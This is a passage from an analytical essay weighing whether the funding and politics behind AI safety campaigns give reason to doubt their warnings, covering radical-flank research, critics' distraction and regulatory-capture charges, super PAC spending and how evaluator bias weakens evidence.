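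Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect outside the laboratory in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify with and support Friends of the Earth more.

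This study looked at a real protest that caused traffic jams, which makes it more convincing in one way than a study that used a story on a screen. But it had no control group, and the annual UN climate summit was in the news in the same weeks. Simpson also worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

AI differs from climate change in ways that could weaken or reverse the effect. Most people in Britain already knew what climate campaigners wanted and had heard of Friends of the Earth. Far fewer could name a moderate AI safety group, so they may judge the whole movement by whichever member they hear about first. The groups also share donors, staff and history, so opponents can more easily present them as a single body. After the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house, industry figures blamed "doomers" in general and did not single out moderates for praise.

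Both projects measured public support for organisations, so they don't show whether radicals help moderates pass a law. That depends on legislators who know the groups well and have their own reasons to link them or keep them apart.

### Trust, and predictions that fail

This research measures support for a group, which is about as close as it comes to measuring trust in a speaker. Researchers could learn more by attributing the same paragraph of warning at random to an Anthropic scientist, a MIRI campaigner, an independent professor or an actor, then asking readers whether they believe it and whether they would believe that person again. None of the experiments described here did this. The result is hard to predict, particularly for company employees. Readers might believe an Anthropic scientist because the warning could hurt Anthropic's business, or disbelieve it because they distrust AI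 companies. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

Nobody seems to have measured how trust changes in the long run when a predicted AI catastrophe doesn't happen. The question is difficult because the public may think a warning has failed even if it wasn't wrong. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. If the chance were about 10%, there would be no such catastrophe nine times out of ten, so a decade without one would hardly count against his estimate. Many people who remember only that an Anthropic scientist warned of extinction might still feel misled.

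If governments restrict AI and no disaster follows, campaigners will say the restrictions worked, and critics will say there was never any danger. People's trust would depend on which explanation they accepted, and a survey that measured only trust in AI safety groups could not distinguish between the two explanations.

To measure the loss of credibility properly, researchers would have to question the same people over several years, starting before anyone knows whether the prediction comes true. They could use Coxon's statement that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Pollsters could ask a few thousand people now how much they trust him, his former employer and the scientists who backed him, then ask the same people again in the early 2030s.

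## Does the funding give reason to doubt the warnings?

How far people trust a warning depends partly on who they think paid for it. Critics who examine the funding of AI safety have reached conclusions that are hard to reconcile. Some, mostly on the left, think billionaires steered researchers and politicians away from the harm AI already does. Others think AI companies advertise danger to sell their products, or to win laws that keep competitors out. David Sacks, now one of Donald Trump's technology advisers, thinks a network of donors paid to frighten the public. An answer to one of these accusations often doesn't address the others.

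### Changing the subject

The most ambitious version of the distraction charge came in 2024 from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They trace AI safety to seven overlapping ideologies, which they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They connect these to the eugenics movement through shared ideas about IQ. They argue that believers expect superintelligence to bring either paradise or extinction, which makes them more eager to build it first. On this view, the donors paid for a way of thinking in which harm to one group of people looks small beside harm to humanity. FLI's Max Tegmark gave critics an example of this thinking in 2023, when he said that once we are all extinct, "all these other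 issues cease to even matter".

Where an idea came from is weak evidence about whether it is true. Several founders of modern statistics were committed eugenicists, yet researchers still use correlation coefficients. But an idea's origins can suggest where a community has blind spots, and researchers can then check for them.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns for accountability in automated systems, puts less weight on history. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to a calculation common among longtermists, who give great weight to people in the far future. By this calculation, an action with even a 1% chance of affecting a nearly endless series of generations has a higher expected value than anything that helps only people alive today. Human rights can then never outweigh it. The probabilities also come from expert opinion,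 because nobody can measure how often superintelligence kills everyone the way they can measure how often a coin lands heads.

This is a good objection to anyone who multiplies a tiny probability by trillions of future lives. But many people now giving warnings don't rely on future lives in their argument. If the chance of extinction within a decade were 1%, the expected loss would be 80 million of the roughly eight billion people already alive. The dispute is then about whether the 1% means anything, and on that point Loi and colleagues are right that a survey collects judgements.

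They also argue that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, because the profits continue if AI stays under control, and nobody is left to care about profits if it doesn't. This argument applies fairly well to grants for alignment research, which costs the companies nothing and may improve their products. It applies much less well to the campaigns, because a halt or compulsory audits would be expensive, and part of the industry has spent heavily to prevent milder rules.

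In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro tried to measure what safety researchers leave out. They had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. In 2020 only one accepted paper in 200 was about safety, but by 2025 the share was 6.4%, and safety papers outnumbered those on ethics. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

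Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. The models had to put each paper in one category. Their instructions defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination and lost privacy, and safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A paper on racial bias in chatbots would therefore usually count as ethics, even if its authors cared about safety. Silva and Oduro's review of the companies' own safety frameworks is stronger evidence. It found that most leading developers set no level of discriminatory harm at which they must act. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

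The same data give little sign that safety research grew at the expense of ethics research. The specialist ethics conferences accepted 138 papers in 2020 and 459 in 2025, which raised their share of the total slightly, from 2.0% to 2.3%. Similarly, in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines did not consistently make readers less worried about present harms. The charge may still be right about governments, because conferences can expand to take more papers, while regulators' staff and senators' time are limited.

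In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Faine Greenwood (2026) adds a complaint about who gets to be an expert. Greenwood imagines a country that ignores its aviation engineers and pays young graduates and drone bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and attack people with drones. The comparison describes fairly well how money can create a profession. But it works only because we already know that dogs won't grow thumbs, so it doesn't help a reader who is unsure whether AI could escape human control.

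### Danger as advertising

The simplest commercial explanation of the warnings is that they help sell AI, because a machine clever enough to kill everyone also sounds capable of routine business tasks such as accounting. A more popular explanation is that large companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Nafeez Ahmed (2026) accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation.

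The Alpena News column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) describes regulatory capture as a company taking control of the people who enforce a law it can't repeal. The columnist's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new carrier on the main routes. A licensing board for AI, staffed by people from the largest laboratories, might behave similarly.

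Scott Alexander calls all of these explanations clearly false. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that plots like these would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander's best evidence on the outsiders comes from people who gave up money or a position. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Alexander also says that Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, which goes too far, because he had just written that Hinton quit one. But people who have left can't be warning the public to raise the value of jobs they no longer have.

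Alexander also has good evidence that Dario Amodei did not invent his fears to sell Anthropic's products. Amodei was already debating the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. According to The New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, OpenAI's Greg Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money?" In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman also called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

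These dates refute the claim that the companies made the danger up. They don't explain why a company talks about it now, or why it prefers one remedy to another. Someone can sincerely fear AI for ten years and then, once he has a trillion-dollar company to protect, come to believe in the remedies that would hurt it least. Anthropic, for example, supports controls on chip exports that would also hold back its Chinese competitors, and its leaders may fully believe their own arguments for the controls.

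Alexander's remark that the plot would be foolish is persuasive about the industry as a whole. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) cites Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors money in politics, as saying that the companies had underestimated how much people despise AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Companies would be unlikely to seek that reputation as a marketing strategy. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the warnings also led within days to calls for a pause, which could hurt sales.

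But a strategy that hurts the industry can still help one company in it. If customers and recruits believe that AI is dangerous, they may prefer the company that seems most careful. In November, the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic unsafe and accused it of exploiting its reputation in this way. The center's own leaders believe that AI could cause extinction, so accepting this version of the marketing charge is no reason to doubt the danger.

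### How independent are the independent experts?

Alexander's argument depends on experts outside the companies having reached their views independently, which critics doubt. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, agrees with him that the warnings aren't "just marketing hype". But Karpf doesn't think sincerity is a reason to believe them, because almost the entire AI safety community also belongs to the rationalist community. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* (October 2026), also finds rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists everywhere, both among the people developing AI and among those raising the alarm. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, gives a long and hostile history of the rationalists, and argues that this history matters now because people from that world are asking the public to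 trust them about AI.

Shared origins do make agreement weaker evidence. If a hundred people were all convinced by the same book, an outsider learns more from their agreement about the book than about AI. Amodei's debate in 2013 shows that he held his views before he had a company, but it took place at MIRI's meeting with Holden Karnofsky, who would later fund the field. Alexander is part of the same circle. He helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project later received the largest grant in Jaan Tallinn's 2025 round. Kokotajlo couldn't have counted on that grant when he risked his shares, but he still ended up inside the network of donors.

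Even Alexander's survey of 1,580 researchers is connected to the donors. AI Impacts, the project behind this series of surveys, received a grant from Elon Musk's gift to FLI in 2015 and another from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund in 2022. Some respondents may also have taken part in funded courses, fellowships or conferences.

The 2023 survey helps test whether funded institutions created the concern, because researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else. If those institutions had created it, these researchers should have been much less worried. They could still have picked up the idea from newspapers, so their answers aren't fully independent evidence, but it is hard to attribute those answers to grants.

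Funding also does not easily explain the warnings from Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, since both were famous long before AI safety had much money. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, has taken money from FLI and Tallinn, but it launched two years after he began warning about extinction in 2023.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, Sacks blamed the public's distrust of AI on fear manufactured by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of donors. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his main evidence, a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Sacks attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

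The gap is large, but Chinese and American respondents differ in many ways besides their exposure to Dustin Moskovitz's grants. They have different newspapers, different governments and different experiences of how new technology has affected their incomes. Sacks would need to show that opinion worsened where or when the donors spent their money. The donors' main subject, the risk of extinction, is one of the things that worries Americans least. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which Americans who oppose data centres in their area mainly mention the environment and their quality of life.

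This reply has become a little weaker since Sacks spoke, because FLI's Protect What's Human advertisements now appeal to ordinary voters' fears. But voters had those fears before the advertisements began.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research Sacks used, said in Fortune that the AI safety ecosystem is not a grassroots movement but "a top down one". That is a reasonable description of the organisations, many of which would close without their donors, but a poor one of public opinion. The Open Philanthropy spokesperson whom Roytburg quotes did not address this point, saying instead that AI has enormous potential and "unprecedented risks" and that the foundation supports nonpartisan work on managing them.

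A more elaborate version of the charge appeared after Coxon's resignation. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, describes a loop in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations find alarming incidents, philanthropists subsidise journalists who report them, and the resulting fear creates demand for more evaluators. In this account, the people who define the danger also become the official judges of it.

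Most of these connections exist. Coefficient Giving, for example, funds both evaluators and Transformer, which reports on them. A loop like this can exaggerate an incident or keep it in the news, but it is less likely to invent one. The break-in at Hugging Face happened, and OpenAI had good reason to wish it hadn't. The foundation would have a much stronger case if it could point to an important incident that someone outside the loop had examined and discredited.

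### Did the donors buy policy?

The best evidence of political influence concerns staff. Brendan Bordelon reported in *Billionaire-backed Horizon AI fellowship network embeds advisers across US government* (2023) that the Horizon Fellowship, with money from Open Philanthropy, placed advisers in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, staff with Open Philanthropy funding worked in all three Senate offices that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had chosen to investigate AI. Loi and colleagues name one of them, Max Katz, who joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told Politico that this network was distorting how policymakers discussed AI safety, and one called the money "overwhelmingly lopsided".

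Outside groups have long paid for experts in Congress. American scientific societies have sent fellows there since the 1970s, and members often welcome the help because they have few technical staff. But those societies represent many disciplines, while here a single foundation with a definite view of which risks mattered most helped supply advisers to the offices planning the Senate's approach. Even without instructions, a fellow who has spent two years reading about catastrophic risk will notice different things in a draft bill from one who has spent them on housing discrimination, and will know different people to invite to a hearing.

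It is harder to find a law that resulted from the donors' money. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a later news report, describes a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was a business opportunity more than an existential danger, and that strict rules would give America's lead to China. The report found that important lawmakers had already softened their language. As late as October 2026, the industry group Leading the Future was still pointing out that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate.

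So the fellowships appear to have bought access and a place on the agenda. That falls well short of buying policy, but it is still a form of power that voters never approved, and a senator should disclose who pays the people advising him.

### The industry's own money

Leading the Future, the largest political group on the other side, is a super PAC that supports candidates who favour rapid AI development and opposes those who want the strictest rules. It started in August 2025, and *Big Money Moves to Block AI Regulations* reports that it had over $100 million at launch. An opinion piece in Common Dreams puts its total at $140 million. By comparison, safety groups and their donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 races by mid-October.

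Brockman and his wife had promised Leading the Future $50 million, as Yildirim (2026) recounts in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, but they gave half. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that he then told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give the rest and called the matter "so much of a distraction". Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, draws on internal messages about the staff's revolt. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that the employees' own political giving had already been closer to that of Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, than to Brockman's.

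The withdrawal embarrassed Leading the Future, but according to Curi the network still had more than $31 million at the end of June and had supported more than 40 candidates. Its rival, Public First, favours tighter regulation and has received $1 million from Amodei. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores in a Democratic primary in New York. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Sledge says this was because the networks had noticed how unpopular AI was.

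Super PACs can spend this money without changing anyone's mind about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement recommended a Democrat in Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". A viewer would have learned nothing about AI from either phrase, but a candidate can easily work out what the sponsor wants.

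This spending counts against the theory that the industry as a whole stokes fear to get regulation, since OpenAI's president and investors paid to defeat people who wanted strict rules. The theory fits Anthropic better, since it pays for groups that support regulation. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the independent researcher Molly White, who thinks the fight mirrors the two companies' commercial rivalry. Their spending is also hard to divide into money for safety and money for industry. The Campaign Legal Center includes Anthropic's gifts in the more than $180 million that AI companies and their leaders have given to industry-affiliated groups, but a supporter of regulation might count those gifts as money for safety.

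A third group, Innovation Council Action, which opposes AI regulation, promised in March 2026 to spend $100 million on the midterm elections. Hashim (2026) reports in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* that the money never appeared, and that the group dissolved its political committee without raising or spending anything. Including the $100 million in a total of industry spending is the same mistake that critics of AI safety make when they count pledges as grants.

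Two of the group's three directors are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm that Sacks founded, and the third appears to be a fundraiser for Vice President JD Vance. Craft says that it is neither a donor nor involved, and that its employees may sit on boards in their own time. Sacks endorsed the group when it launched, and it repeats his warnings about regulatory capture. He could still be right about regulatory capture, but these ties mean that he belongs to a network of wealthy people with political goals, which is what he accuses his opponents of.

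### Ten thousand tweets

Sacks was one of many who attacked AI safety after Coxon's resignation. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was behind the attacks. He published the analysis in Model Republic, which belongs to The Midas Project, the AI watchdog he founded. He therefore has a side in the dispute, and his critics could fairly ask who funds him.

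Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the evaluator METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine predated the resignation, and each became much more common after it. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action or Andreessen Horowitz. Johnston concludes that the critics' accusation of a bought campaign applies equally to them and to the people they accuse.

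The analysis is good evidence that people with a financial or political stake were prominent in the backlash, but it can't show what share of the backlash they made up. Johnston looked for accounts spreading these arguments, so he has no sample of ordinary critics to compare them with. He acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry, and a few were left-wing writers who think the warnings are corporate hype.

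The sharp rise doesn't establish coordination either. Coxon's thread had 173 million views by then, and thousands of people who had never spoken to each other would have responded in the same week. The safety side became much louder at the same time, and a similar search of its accounts would presumably have turned up many grantees of Coefficient Giving. To prove a campaign, Johnston would need evidence of payments, shared scripts or private messages, because the tweets alone don't show whether a critic was paid or simply annoyed. The Midas Project has found some evidence of that kind elsewhere, including signs that paid influencers spread Innovation Council Action's videos.

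### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Some wealthy people agree that AI is a serious risk, but Adelstein told Fortune that this "isn't an argument against it". He is right, and Sacks's investments and Yann LeCun's AI company aren't arguments against their views either. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief because of where it came from. A doctor who earns money from every operation may still be right that a patient needs one.

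But the patient would be wise to get a second opinion, because he can't examine the evidence himself. Most people are in that position with AI. Funding matters to them because it affects how much they can learn from what an expert says.

A made-up example shows how much bias can weaken a warning. Suppose that 10 of 100 new AI models have some dangerous ability. A careful evaluator detects it in 9 of those 10, and wrongly reports it in 9 of the 90 safe models. Half of the 18 alarming reports are correct, so a report should raise a reader's estimate of danger from 10% to 50%. Now suppose another evaluator, whose donors like alarming results, reports danger in 95% of the dangerous models but also in 60% of the safe ones. Only about 15% of its alarming reports are correct, so a report should raise the reader's estimate only from 10% to about 15%. The biased report is very weak evidence of danger,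 but it isn't evidence that the model is safe, although people who say "they're paid to say that" often treat it that way.

Funding is therefore most useful as a guide to where to look for distortion. It is good evidence of which questions researchers ask, because donors choose those quite openly. Loi and colleagues ask whether AI that violates people's rights could weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against any great danger. This question has received little attention, and they admit that it needs research. The field could fund that research, since it spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing catastrophe.

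Funding also affects whose concerns policymakers hear. The Senate offices with funded fellows had someone to explain how an AI might deceive its makers, but perhaps nobody to explain how a welfare office's software rejects valid claims. Even if the fellows were right about everything, the senators heard only part of what they needed to know.

Unpublished studies are the hardest to allow for. If 20 funded teams each test a harmless model, using a test that gives a false alarm one time in 20, on average one team will find something frightening. If that team publishes and the other 19 decide their results are too dull to write up, readers will see a single worrying study, and every sentence in it may be honest. Industry laboratories have the opposite temptation, to publish reassuring results and withhold worrying ones. In either case, readers can't correct for the missing studies by finding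 out who funded the published one.

Donors could reduce this problem cheaply by requiring grantees to register each test before running it and to publish the result whatever it is. They could also pay outsiders to repeat the most important experiments, which would help much more than further debate about motives.
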